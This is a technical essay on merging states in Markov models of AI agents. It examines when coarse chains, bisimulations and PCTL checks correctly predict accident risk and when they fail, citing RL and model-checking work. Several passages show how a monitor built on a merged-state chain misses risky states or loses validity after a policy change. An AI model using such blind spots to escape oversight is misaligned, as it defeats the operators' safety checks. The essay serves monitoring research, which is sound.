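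A model can correctly predict how much time a system spends in each state and still get the speed of a change wrong. Yang and Roux (2008), in *Src Kinase Conformational Activation*, simulated an enzyme switching from an inactive to an active shape and sorted the shapes into 25 groups. The model's slowest timescale leveled off only at a lag of about 500 nanoseconds. At 25 nanoseconds, the model still matched the share of time the enzyme spent in each group, but Yang and Roux note that the way they built the matrix guaranteed this match. At short lags, the model did not reproduce the mean time to activation.

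Their data contain only 16 complete activations, lasting between 90 nanoseconds and 9 microseconds, so the observed mean is itself uncertain. The simulation also used a simplified protein, with one bead for each amino acid. Yang and Roux blame the mismatch on both the shortage of data and the grouping, but their results can't separate the two. The walker shows that the grouping alone can cause such a failure.

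The next table sorts the quantities by what it takes to get them right with unlimited data when the partition isn't lumpable.

| Quantity | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Long-run share of time in each coarse state | Long-run weights, with any partition and any lag |
| Share of steps that go from one coarse state to another | Weights that match the process of interest, with any partition and any lag |
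| Slow correlations | A long enough lag |
| Mean first-passage time from source to sink | Source–sink weights, or a long lag if the system stays in each coarse state for longer still |
| Average committor of a coarse state | Both matrices and a reversible system, or the same condition on the lag |
| Committor of a particular fine state | A finer partition |

### When runs end in harm or success

Safety questions tend to fall in the lower half of this table because their answers are often first-passage times or committors. It helps that, unlike proteins, agents usually have runs with a definite beginning and end, which a developer can often record in full.

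Suppose every run of the walker starts at position 3 and stops when it reaches either A, which means success, or D, which means harm. Twenty percent of runs end in harm. A chain fitted to an unlimited number of complete runs predicts exactly 20 percent harm for a run that starts in B, and it also predicts the correct average length, six steps. As with long-run shares, this is because the fitted chain visits each coarse state as often per run as the real walker does and moves from there to harm equally often, so the total matches. Both predictions are correct for any partition, as long as the data include every run from start to finish and future runs start in the same way.

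The same chain is wrong about runs in progress. It gives a walker in C a 47 percent chance of harm, but 67 percent of the steps that real runs spend in C belong to runs that end in harm. Even from position 5, the safer of the two positions, the risk is 60 percent. A monitor that used the chain and raised an alarm at 50 percent would never raise one in C, even though the chain predicts the overall accident rate perfectly. Counting how many visits to C end in harm would give the right average without a Markov assumption, but it requires enough accidents to count.

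In the kitchen example from the first section, the 20 percent risk for a whole run has no aggregation error because all 30 runs were complete. The 35 percent risk once the stove is on depends on the Markov assumption. The 20 percent estimate also holds only while the tasks stay the same. If the walker's runs began at position 4 instead of 3, 40 percent of them would end in harm, but a chain fitted to the old runs would still predict 20 percent.

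A model built from short fragments loses even the guarantee for whole runs. If the fragments cover positions 3 to 6 evenly, the chain gives a risk of 33 percent for a run starting in B. That is too high for runs that start at position 3 and too low for those that start at position 4, so developers can't assume that the chain overestimates the risk.

Predictions of whether harm will occur by a deadline can also be wrong, even when the chain is fitted to complete runs. The walker needs at least four steps to get from position 3 to D, but the fitted chain gives a 1.6 percent chance of harm within two steps. The chain has the correct average run length but allows accidents sooner than they can happen, so an operator can't tell from the average how much time there is to intervene.

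## What does reinforcement learning theory guarantee about merged states?

Researchers in reinforcement learning merge states so that a learner can find a good policy with less data and computing time. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) sets three goals for an abstraction: it should still allow near-optimal behavior, be efficient to learn, and make planning or learning faster. These goals don't include predicting accidents, so the theory's guarantees are about reward and apply to safety only if the reward accounts for harm.

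Most of the guarantees concern value. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. If each reward is at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the largest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the only reward is a 1 for an accident that ends the run, the value of a state is the chance of an accident, with later accidents counting less. The action value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

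### What an abstraction can preserve

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman classified state abstractions by what they preserve. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three of these classes. A model-preserving abstraction merges states only if each action has the same immediate reward in those states and the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. A value-preserving abstraction requires only that each action has the same value in those states, and a policy-preserving abstraction requires only that the policy chooses the same action in them.

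Suppose an agent can deploy a software update or do nothing, which pays 0. Deploying leads to one of several outcomes, which pay at the next step and end the run. (The table omits the discount for that one step.)

| State | Outcome of deploying | Value of deploying | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pays 0.9 for certain | 0.9 | 0% |
| A′ | Same as A, but the log has different wording | 0.9 | 0% |
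| B | Pays 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise an accident that pays 0 | 0.9 | 10% |
| C | Pays 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise an accident that pays 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

A model-preserving abstraction can merge A with A′ but not with B, because B leads to different outcomes. A value-preserving abstraction can also merge B, because deploying is worth 0.9 in all three states. A policy-preserving abstraction can merge all four states and still lead to the best decision every time, because deploying is always the best choice. But if the agent visits the four states equally often, a chain fitted to the merged group gives an accident risk of 15 percent, while the real risk ranges from 0 to 50 percent depending on the state.

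### Correct values without the Markov property

Merging A with B can also make the next coarse state depend on earlier states as well as the current one. Suppose the agent reaches A after testing the update and B after skipping the tests, and the partition distinguishes testing from skipping. The previous coarse state then shows whether the risk is 0 or 10 percent, but a first-order chain predicts from the current state alone.

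Even so, a coarse model built this way gives the right action values. If V(B) is the optimal value shared by all members of a coarse state B, then each fine state s satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s, a, B) V(B),

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and p(s, a, B) is the probability that action a leads from s to B. Merged states have the same left-hand side, so any weighted average of their right-hand sides gives the same number. The true action values therefore solve the coarse model's equations, whatever the mix of fine states in the data. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, note that planning with such an abstraction is consistent, meaning that it finds an optimal policy if there are enough data for every state and action.

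Giving up the Markov property can make the abstract problem much smaller, as *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out. But without a guarantee such as equal action values, it can cause problems. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a deterministic system with four fine states, two of which are merged. If the agent has been choosing its actions at random, a certain action leads from the merged state to a particular coarse state with probability 0.5. If we also know the agent's previous state and action, that probability can be 1. The relevant history may be arbitrarily long, because the agent can repeat an action that keeps it in the merged state. The paper adds that if the policy changes during learning, an algorithm that makes a limited number of mistakes with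 the fine states can make an unlimited number with the coarse ones.

### Bisimulation

For predicting behavior, the model-preserving level is the most useful of the three. Its usual formal version is bisimulation, which Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig developed for decision processes. A partition is a bisimulation if any two merged states s and s′ satisfy

R(s, a) = R(s′, a) and p(s, a, B) = p(s′, a, B)

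for every action a and every coarse state B. If there is only one action and no reward, the first condition disappears and the second is the Kemeny–Snell condition for strong lumpability. (Usage varies. Allen and colleagues treat bisimulation as the strictest type in Li, Walsh and Littman's classification, while *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* argues that it can allow coarser partitions than the model-preserving type.)

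A bisimulation based only on rewards can leave out accidents. For example, another state might be like B except that a failed update is harmless instead of causing an accident. Both kinds of failure give a reward of 0 and end the run, so the coarsest bisimulation merges them. It therefore also merges the two states that lead to them, and the resulting model gives every reward correctly but has no accident state. The remedy is to give accidents their own reward or label, as definitions used for guarantees in temporal logic do.

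A second problem is that bisimulation compares the effects of actions, not how often the policy chooses them. Suppose two wordings of a request lead to bisimilar states. In both, running a command as administrator causes an accident with probability 0.1, and running it as an ordinary user never does. If the trained policy uses administrator rights only for the first wording, the risk of an accident is 10 percent for that wording and 0 for the other. The partition is a bisimulation of the decision process, but the chain we get by freezing the policy isn't lumpable. It is lumpable if the policy also has the same action probabilities in merged states, because their probabilities of moving to each group of merged states are then averages of the same numbers with the same weights.

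Requiring the same action to have the same effect can also be too strict. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking, where moving the free leg forward requires a command to the right leg at one moment and to the left leg at the next. A homomorphism of decision processes can merge such states by matching each action in one state with an equivalent action in the other. The chain produced by a trained policy is then lumpable if the policy chooses matched actions equally often in the merged states.

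### Distances between states

Exact bisimulation has the same weakness as exact lumpability, in that a tiny difference in probabilities is enough to keep two states apart. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced the yes-or-no condition with a distance:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a) ].

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition of d is circular, but we can compute d by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle. The final distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

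For example, take the agent from the second section that always restarts with a careful step after harm. Count each harm as a reward of 1 and set γ to 0.99. There is only one action, so the maximum drops out. To turn the distribution after a careful step into the one after a sloppy step, we move 0.75 of the probability from careful to sloppy and 0.10 from careful to harm. If x is the distance from careful to sloppy and y is the distance from careful to harm, then

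x = 0.99 (0.75x + 0.10y) and y = 1 + 0.099x,

which gives x ≈ 0.40. The one-step difference in risk is only 0.1, but sloppiness tends to persist, and the distance includes its later effects.

The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. In this example, the expected number of accidents, with later ones discounted, is 3.67 from a careful step and 4.04 from a sloppy one. The difference is 0.37, close to the limit of 0.40. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* proves a similar result for a distance that matches equivalent actions, and shows that this distance gives a tighter limit than bisimulation metrics do.

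### How wrong can the values be?

Measuring one-step differences is often easier than computing these distances. Suppose that for every action, the rewards of merged states differ by at most ε_R, and the absolute differences between their probabilities of moving to each coarse state add up to at most ε_P. (ε_P is twice the mismatch ε defined in the second section.) Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Each coarse state's rewards and transition probabilities are averages over its members, so they differ from those of any member by at most the same amounts.

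First consider the error from a single step. The reward contributes at most ε_R. The error in the transition probabilities matters only to the extent that coarse states have different values. These values lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so none is further than R_max/(2(1 − γ)) from the midpoint. Subtracting the midpoint from all of them changes nothing, because the errors in the probabilities add up to zero. The error from one step is therefore at most

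δ = ε_R + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)).

Now let e be the largest error in any action value. It consists of the error from the present step and the discounted error in the values that follow, so e ≤ δ + γe. Rearranging gives e ≤ δ/(1 − γ), or in full

e ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · (ε_R + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1 − γ))).

The outer factor of 1/(1 − γ) is necessary, but *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) omits it from a bound of this form. If two states each lead only to themselves, with a reward of 0 at every step in one and ε_R in the other, their values are 0 and ε_R/(1 − γ). Merging them gives both the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least ε_R/(2(1 − γ)) for one of them. When γ is 0.99, that is 50ε_R, but the printed bound allows only ε_R. Rosas's proof of a related bound includes the factor.

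The factor makes a large difference over long runs. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, ε_R = 0 and ε_P = 0.01, the bound is

100 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 50 = 49.5.

Values can't exceed 100, so an estimate of 50 for every state would never be wrong by more than 50. The guarantee is hardly better, even though merging changes the probability of any coarse event at the next step by at most half a percentage point. To guarantee an error of at most 1, ε_P would have to be about 0.0002.

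### Are such bounds realistic?

The bound can be close to the real error. Suppose two merged states each give a reward of 1 per step. The safe state always leads back to itself. The risky state leads back to itself with probability 0.995 and otherwise to an accident, after which there is no more reward. ε_P is again 0.01, and the true values are 100 for the safe state and 66.9 for the risky one. If nearly all the data come from the safe state, the coarse model gives both a value of about 100. Its error for the risky state is 33.1, two-thirds of the bound. With an accident risk of 0.0005 per step instead of 0.005, the error is 4.7 and the bound is 4.95, so no general bound based on these quantities can be much lower.

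In other cases the bound is far larger than the actual error. Merging the agent's careful and sloppy steps gives an ε_P of 0.2 and a bound of 990, which is useless for values that can't exceed 100. The actual error is at most 0.23, since the coarse chain predicts 3.81 discounted accidents from a working step and the true values are 3.67 and 4.04.

One reason for the gap is that an accident here only leads to a restart, so the values of the coarse states differ by about 1 instead of 100. Using this actual range lowers the bound to about 9.5. Most of the remaining gap is due to errors that cancel. The chain's risk is too high while the agent is careful and too low while it is sloppy, and the agent keeps switching between the two. In the previous example, the system never switches, so the errors all go in the same direction. Molecular modelers rely on a similar effect when they assume that a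 system's position inside a coarse state soon stops affecting where it goes next. ε_R and ε_P describe only one step, so we can't tell from them whether errors will cancel over many steps.

### Good decisions from a poor model

A learner can choose well even when its values are inaccurate, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) bounds the value lost by using the coarse model's best policy in the real system. If the optimal action values of merged states are within ε of each other, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

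The coarse model's action values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. The model may overestimate one action by this amount and underestimate the best action by the same amount, so each choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Summing the discounted losses over all later choices gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε. It reaches the maximum possible value of 100 when ε is 0.005, so it is informative only if the action values of merged states agree almost perfectly. The bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities is looser still, at

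2ε (1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where n is the number of fine states. For 1,000 fine states, it becomes meaningless once ε exceeds about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Abel and colleagues prove similar bounds for two other rules, which compare how the optimal action values are distributed over the actions.

We can infer little from these results about whether a coarse model predicts harm correctly. In the deployment example, merging all four states does not reduce the agent's reward, but the merged state's accident risk of 15 percent is wrong for each of the original states.

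Splitting states further doesn't always improve a guarantee. *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes* (Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues) reports unexpected cases in which finer partitions don't give better lower bounds, although they do in planning problems without randomness. When data are scarce, a finer partition also increases estimation error. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) uses a statistical test to choose between candidate abstractions in this situation.

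### Abstractions for one fixed policy

To study a trained system, we don't need to compare actions that it never takes. In 2020, Pablo Samuel Castro introduced a version of bisimulation for a fixed policy. It averages rewards and transition probabilities over the policy's choices instead of taking the maximum over actions. Two states are at distance zero if they have the same average reward and lead to the same futures under that policy. Apart from the rewards, this is strong lumpability of the chain we get by freezing the policy. Castro's version correctly separates the two wordings in the administrator example, and it can merge states in which the policy takes different actions with the same effects.

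A merge that is exact under one policy can fail when the policy changes. Suppose an agent works on two databases, one with a backup and one without, and never deletes anything. If the databases are otherwise equivalent, we can merge their states without error. If a developer then updates the model and the agent begins to delete records, a deletion is harmless in the database with a backup and an accident in the other. The old partition can't distinguish the two cases, and we couldn't have found the difference in the old logs, because they contain no deletions. New instructions from a user could change the agent's behavior in the same way without any change to the model.

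Full bisimulation would not have merged the databases, because it compares every possible action. But an agent that can type any command has an enormous number of possible actions, and two states rarely respond identically to all of them. Allen and colleagues therefore say that full bisimulation may be too strong and the policy-specific version too weak. As a compromise, they propose an abstraction that is Markov for policies that act the same way in merged states. For safety, one could use the policy-specific version but also require merged states to respond alike to a short list of dangerous actions, such as deleting data or sending money.

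### Compressing states and actions together

Rosas uses bisimulation distances to decide how much detail a learner needs. The method comes from rate–distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress data for a given amount of error. It chooses an abstraction that minimizes

information kept + β × average distance,

where the distance is between each pair of a state and an action and the pair that represents it after compression. A small β gives a coarse abstraction and a large β gives a detailed one. The assignment can be soft, meaning that a state belongs to several groups with different probabilities, so the result isn't always a partition.

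The learner starts with a coarse abstraction and makes it finer as it improves. Rosas proves that the error in its values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the learner is from solving the coarse problem, and the second measures the error caused by the abstraction. Once the first is as small as the second, further work on the same abstraction helps little, so the learner moves to a finer one.

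Rosas tested the method on three small tasks with known transition probabilities: walking through four rooms, driving a taxi passenger to a destination, and finding a key to open a door. The table shows how much of the original set of state–action pairs each method kept. For the rate–distortion method, this is an effective number, calculated from the information kept at the first abstraction whose policy was optimal.

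| Task | State–action pairs | Exact bisimulation | Exact homomorphism | Rate–distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation merged no states in any of the tasks, even though they are simple and artificial. The rate–distortion method could discard more information because it allows errors in value that don't change the best action. In a fourth task, rebooting failed machines in a ring of up to seven, the share of information needed to reach 99 percent of the best performance fell as the ring grew.

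However, the method minimizes the average distance, while the guarantee depends on the largest. Rosas shows that the largest error can equal the average divided by the smallest state weight. With 1,000 equally weighted states, an average error of 0.01 could mean an error of 10 in one state and none elsewhere. The average could therefore be low even when the error is large in a state that leads to an accident.

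### Compact states for language model agents

Chittepu and colleagues apply state abstraction to an agent's memory. A language model agent normally receives the whole history of its task at every step. They replace this history with a compact state, which a short Python program computes from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. A language model proposes changes to the program, and a genetic algorithm keeps the versions that work best. During this search, a program must achieve at least 90 percent of the success rate of the same agent with its full history.

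The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna on ten families of tasks, six in a simulated household called ALFWorld and four in the science environment ScienceWorld. On 254 new tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded 81.9 percent of the time with the compact state and 80.2 percent with the full history, a difference of 1.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3). With a window of recent history about as long as the compact state, it succeeded 71.9 percent of the time.

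The amount of text the model received fell by up to 71 percent in ALFWorld and 57 percent in ScienceWorld, but the reductions varied widely. For two of the ten families, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps. In a longer navigation task, the average input fell by 95 percent, from 3,967 tokens to 218, without a statistically significant change in success.

The programs are readable, so we can see what each one keeps. When the task is to find an object and put it somewhere, the program records the agent's location, the object it is holding, the places it has searched and the current phase of the task. Chittepu and colleagues also hid parts of the state to see which ones mattered. In the cleaning tasks, the agent never explicitly mentioned the record of which objects were already clean, but hiding it cut success from 73 to 4 percent because the agent kept cleaning the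 same object until it ran out of steps. So an agent's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to which distinctions a coarse model can drop.

These abstractions are also tied to one policy. When Chittepu and colleagues gave the ALFWorld programs to a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B, its success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with its full history, a difference that could be due to chance. They caution that the programs aren't guaranteed to transfer and recommend repeating the search when the model changes.

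Their criterion is weaker than preserving the policy, because the agent may take different actions as long as it succeeds about as often. It doesn't require the compact states to form a Markov chain or to predict what the environment will do. It also doesn't count accidents, so two memory programs could pass equally well even if one led the agent to take more risks. Counting accidents would help only with enough runs. At an accident rate of 1 in 1,000, the 762 runs with the compact state would contain fewer than one accident on average, and even if the rate doubled, the increase would usually go unnoticed.

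## Which safety properties survive merging states?

A bound on lost reward doesn't tell us whether a coarse model predicts harm correctly. A more direct approach is to state the safety requirement and ask which partitions of the states preserve whether the system meets it. Much of the theory comes from probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that studies how to calculate whether a random system meets a formal requirement.

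### Writing the requirement down

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property of an agent as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order and timing of events. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities. In *Robust PCTL Model Checking* (D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen, 2012), the simplest formulas are labels such as "hazard" or "alarm", which are true or false in each state, and we can combine them with "and" and "not". A path satisfies Φ U≤k Ψ (read "Φ until Ψ") if it reaches a state where Ψ is true within k steps and Φ is true at every step before that. A state satisfies P≤p [...] if paths from it meet the condition in brackets with probability at most p.

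F≤k Ψ is short for "true U≤k Ψ" and means that Ψ becomes true within k steps. Without the k, there is no deadline.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never enter a hazard state | P≤0 [F hazard] |
| Stay out of it for 100 steps | P≤0 [F≤100 hazard] |
| After an alarm, stop within 5 steps with probability at least 0.99 | P≤0 [F (alarm and not P≥0.99 [F≤5 stopped])] |
| Keep the probability of harm within 100 steps to 1 percent or less | P≤0.01 [F≤100 hazard] |

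The third formula has one probability inside another and means that the agent never reaches a state where the alarm is on and the chance of stopping in time is below 99 percent. Committors can be written in the same language, since the chance of harm before the task is complete is the probability of "(not complete) U hazard".

A partition that preserves a formula does not help if the formula does not express the intended property. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning.

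### The exact result

If a partition is a probabilistic bisimulation that respects the labels, every PCTL formula built from those labels holds in the coarse chain exactly when it holds in the original chain.

To see why, let r_k(x) be the probability that a path from x satisfies Φ U≤k Ψ, and suppose that merged states agree on whether Φ and Ψ are true. If Ψ is true in x, the probability is 1, and if both are false, it is 0. If only Φ is true, then r_0(x) = 0, and for larger k we look one step ahead:

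r_k(x) = Σ p(x, B) r_{k−1}(B).

If merged states agree on r_{k−1}, they also agree on r_k, because their totals p(x, B) are equal. They therefore all meet the limit p or all miss it, so they agree on the whole formula, and we can use it inside a larger one. Letting k go to infinity covers formulas with no deadline. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) note in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that the result extends to PCTL*, which allows more complicated patterns over time.

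D'Innocenzo and colleagues use the dice game craps as an example. A first roll of 7 or 11 wins, and 2, 3 or 12 loses. Any other total becomes the player's point, and the player keeps rolling until they either win by rolling the point again or lose by rolling a 7. The Markov chain for this game has nine states, six of them for the possible points. Totals of 4 and 10 each come up in 3 of 36 rolls, so we can merge those two points. We can merge 5 with 9 and 6 with 8 for the same reason. The smaller chain has six states and gives exact answers. For example, a player whose point is 4 or 10 wins with probability 3/(3 + 6) = 1/3.

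Bisimulation is stricter than some questions require. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) gives an example that can be adapted to two agents, each of which causes harm at its second step in half of all runs. The first agent's outcome is undetermined until that step. The second agent's first step leads either to a state where harm is certain or to one where harm is impossible. If those states carry the same label, each sequence of labels has the same probability for both agents. But only the second agent can reach a state where harm is certain at the next step. PCTL can express this difference, so no bisimulation merges the two starting states. The difference doesn't affect the accident rate, but it matters to an operator who wants to know when to intervene.

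### Why hazards need their own label

A partition based only on rewards can merge accidents with harmless outcomes. Suppose an agent always earns a reward of 1 for its task, but in 1 percent of runs it also leaves customer data exposed. If we merge the safe and exposed endings into one state, the chain still predicts the reward perfectly. But its estimate of the exposure risk is zero if we label the merged state harmless, and 100 percent if we label it a hazard. Using the 1 percent average would assign the same risk to a run that never opened the data and one that did.

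*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) therefore requires an abstraction to preserve labels, and uses separate bisimulation distances for rewards and labels. The reward distance between the two endings is 0, provided nothing that happens afterwards separates them, but their label distance is 1, the maximum.

### How the error grows with time

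Exact bisimulations are as rare as lumpable partitions, so we usually have to accept some mismatch. Let ε be the one-step mismatch between merged states defined in the second section. If merged states have the same labels, Bian and Abate's theorem limits the error in the probability of any event during the first N steps to

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

We can understand this bound by running the real system and the coarse chain side by side. Their next-step probabilities differ by at most ε, so we can link their random draws to make them move to the same coarse state with probability at least 1 − ε. They then stay together for N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. While they are together they have the same labels, so the answer can differ only in runs where they separate.

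The bound is slightly lower than the Nε given earlier, and it covers events that depend on the whole path, such as entering a hazard state at any time up to step N.

| Steps | Largest error, ε = 0.001 | Largest error, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 4.9% |

The bound works well over short periods. Bian and Abate test it on a weather model in which the chance of rain depends on humidity, a continuous quantity that they divide into 1,000 intervals. The coarse chain gives a 36.54 percent chance of two rainy days in a row within three days, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.3 percentage points. The exact answer is 36.58 percent. Agents often run for much longer than three steps, but Dantas and colleagues find that existing runtime monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short periods.

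We have to measure ε between all pairs of merged states, not just between neighbors. For example, if the chance of immediate harm rises from 0 to 1 across 101 states in steps of 0.01, a clustering algorithm that links similar states could put them all in one group. Bian and Abate use a chain like this to show that a weaker definition of approximate bisimulation, used by D'Innocenzo and colleagues, can fail after two steps. Under that definition, a state that leads to the harmless end of the chain counts as similar to one that leads to the harmful end, although harm is impossible from the first and certain from the second. The example also contradicts the simpler of the two error formulas in *Robust PCTL Model Checking*, which limits the difference here to less than 0.05.

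The paper's method of dealing with errors is still useful if we take the error from a valid bound. To show that a risk is at most 5 percent when the error could be up to 1 percentage point, we check that the coarse chain's risk is at most 4 percent. If the chain's risk is above 6 percent, the real system's risk exceeds 5 percent, and between 4 and 6 percent we can't tell. D'Innocenzo and colleagues call a formula robust if no state falls into this undecided range for the formula or any of its parts, and they prove that approximately bisimilar states agree on robust formulas.

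### Risks with no deadline

Suppose a system has two harmless-looking states. It never leaves the first, but from the second it moves to a hazard state with probability ε at each step. Over N steps, the risk is 0 from the first state and 1 − (1 − ε)^N from the second, so Bian and Abate's bound can't be improved in general. If ε is one in a million, the two risks differ by only about 0.1 percentage points over 1,000 steps. With no deadline, however, the risk is 0 from the first state and 1 from the second for any ε > 0. If we merge the states, any single estimate of this risk is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

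The situation is better when runs end. Spork and colleagues give a bound, first proved in control theory, for the probability of ever reaching a hazard:

error ≤ ε × average number of steps until the outcome is settled.

The outcome is settled once the system reaches either the hazard or a state from which the hazard is impossible. These safe states need their own label, so the two states above can't be merged. In the kitchen example, 30 runs took 284 steps, or about 9.5 each. A mismatch of 0.001 could therefore change the 20 percent risk by at most about 1 percentage point, even though runs have no fixed length limit. For runs that average 1,000 steps, the same mismatch gives a bound of 100 percentage points, which doesn't rule out any level of risk. It can also be hard to tell from logs whether the hazard is impossible from a state or just rare.

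Uncertainty about the probabilities causes a similar problem even when a partition looks exact. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues warn in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* that merging may then be unsafe, because a tiny correction to an estimated probability can change a long-run risk from 0 to 1. They propose merging only robustly bisimilar states. Two states are robustly bisimilar if two copies of the system, one started in each, can be linked so that they are certain to reach the same state at the same time. A small error in the probabilities is then unlikely to make the copies diverge before they meet.

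This safeguard can make the reduced models much larger. Fatmi and colleagues tested it on 170 standard models and Java programs. In the most extreme case, ordinary bisimulation reduced 111,294 states to 81 in 0.2 seconds, while the robust version kept 38,770 and took 49 minutes. For many other models, the two methods produced reduced models of the same size, and for ten the robust version ran out of memory.

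### Bounds that err on the safe side

For safety, we often need to know only that the risk does not exceed some limit. The simplest case is whether the system can reach a hazard at all. We draw an arrow from one coarse state to another whenever any member of the first can move to any member of the second. If no sequence of arrows leads to the hazard, the real system can't reach it, whether or not the coarse process is Markov.

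Merging states can create paths that no real run can take. Suppose the merged state "file open" includes both read-only and writable files, a search opens files only as read-only, and only writable files can be deleted. The diagram then has such a path from searching to deletion. This is a false alarm, which is safer than false reassurance. The method needs a list of every possible move, but logs contain only the moves that have happened.

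An interval chain adds probabilities to this idea. For each coarse state A, it records the lowest and highest probability with which any member moves to each coarse state. An upper limit u(A) on the probability of ever reaching the hazard then solves

u(A) = max Σ p(B) u(B), with u = 1 in the hazard state and u = 0 in the safe end state,

where the maximum is over all sets of probabilities p(B) that stay within A's intervals and add up to one. (If there are several solutions, the smallest one is the limit.) Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives a lower limit. These limits are valid even if the coarse process has a long memory, because history can change only how likely each member of A is. The next-step probabilities are always an average over the members, so they stay within the intervals.

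In the kitchen example, the agent has a 25 percent chance of walking out with the stove on if the user has just called and a 1.25 percent chance otherwise. Suppose nothing else in this coarse state affects the next move, and the other moves keep the same relative probabilities in both cases.

| Starting point | Lower limit | Fitted chain | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove off, agent in | 6% | 20% | 42% |
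| Stove on, agent in | 10% | 35% | 74% |

The upper limit is loose because it assumes the user calls at every step. Still, the two limits prove that the risk with the stove on is always between 5 and 80 percent. They don't show whether it is always below 50 percent. *Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems* describes another abstraction whose positive and negative results both carry over to the real system, and it works on models where bisimulation fails.

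Simulation relations can also give one-sided bounds. We rank states by how dangerous they are and build a model that is always at least as likely as the real system to move to the more dangerous ones. Within the model, higher-ranked states must also be at least as likely as lower-ranked ones to lead to other high-ranked states. For the agent from the second section that is either careful or sloppy, we can treat every working step as sloppy, with a 10 percent risk of harm. This gives an 88 percent chance of harm within 20 steps, which is above the real chance of 53 percent after a restart and 76 percent if the agent is already sloppy. The fitted chain gives 56 percent in both cases, which is much too low for the second.

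### Rare hazards

As explained in the second section, ε times the number of steps has to be small compared with the probability of harm. If the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm over 1,000 steps, ε has to be below about one in a million. With a larger ε, D'Innocenzo and colleagues' method tightens the limit to below zero, which no system can meet. Ruling out a difference of this size with 95 percent confidence, even in just the probability of harm, would take about three million independent steps without harm from each kind of merged state.

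ε also includes differences that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose two merged states differ by 0.2 in how often they lead to one harmless coarse state instead of another. The general error bound is then almost 100 percent after 1,000 steps. But if no fine state outside the hazard has more than a one-in-a-million chance of moving into it in one step, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the other differences are. A separate worst-case limit on moves into the hazard state is therefore better than relying on one overall mismatch.

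We can also measure the mismatch as a ratio. Suppose each merged state's probability of moving to any coarse state is at most 1 + δ times the chain's. The probability of a path of N steps is a product of N such probabilities, so the real risk is at most (1 + δ)^N times the predicted one. With δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the real risk is at most about 10.5 percent higher than predicted, whether the chain predicts 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. This condition is demanding because it must hold even for the rarest moves, and it fails if a merged state can make any move that has probability zero in the chain. In the kitchen example, the chance of walking out after a call is more than four times what the chain gives, so δ would have to be more than 3.

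### Do merged states share a safe choice?

A controller that chooses an agent's next action may not need accurate probabilities, but it needs merged states to share an acceptable action. Li and Shen (2026) tested this for language models in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*. Their controller chooses whether the model should assist with a request, ask for clarification or decline. It receives the text of the applicable policy and a few on/off features of the model's internal activity, so it must treat two requests alike if their policy and features are the same.

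In one such pair, the first request was for legitimate help, including a referral and an accessible meeting, and the second was for fabricated supporting documents. Human raters scored the responses, and Li and Shen converted the scores to a loss from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate help | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
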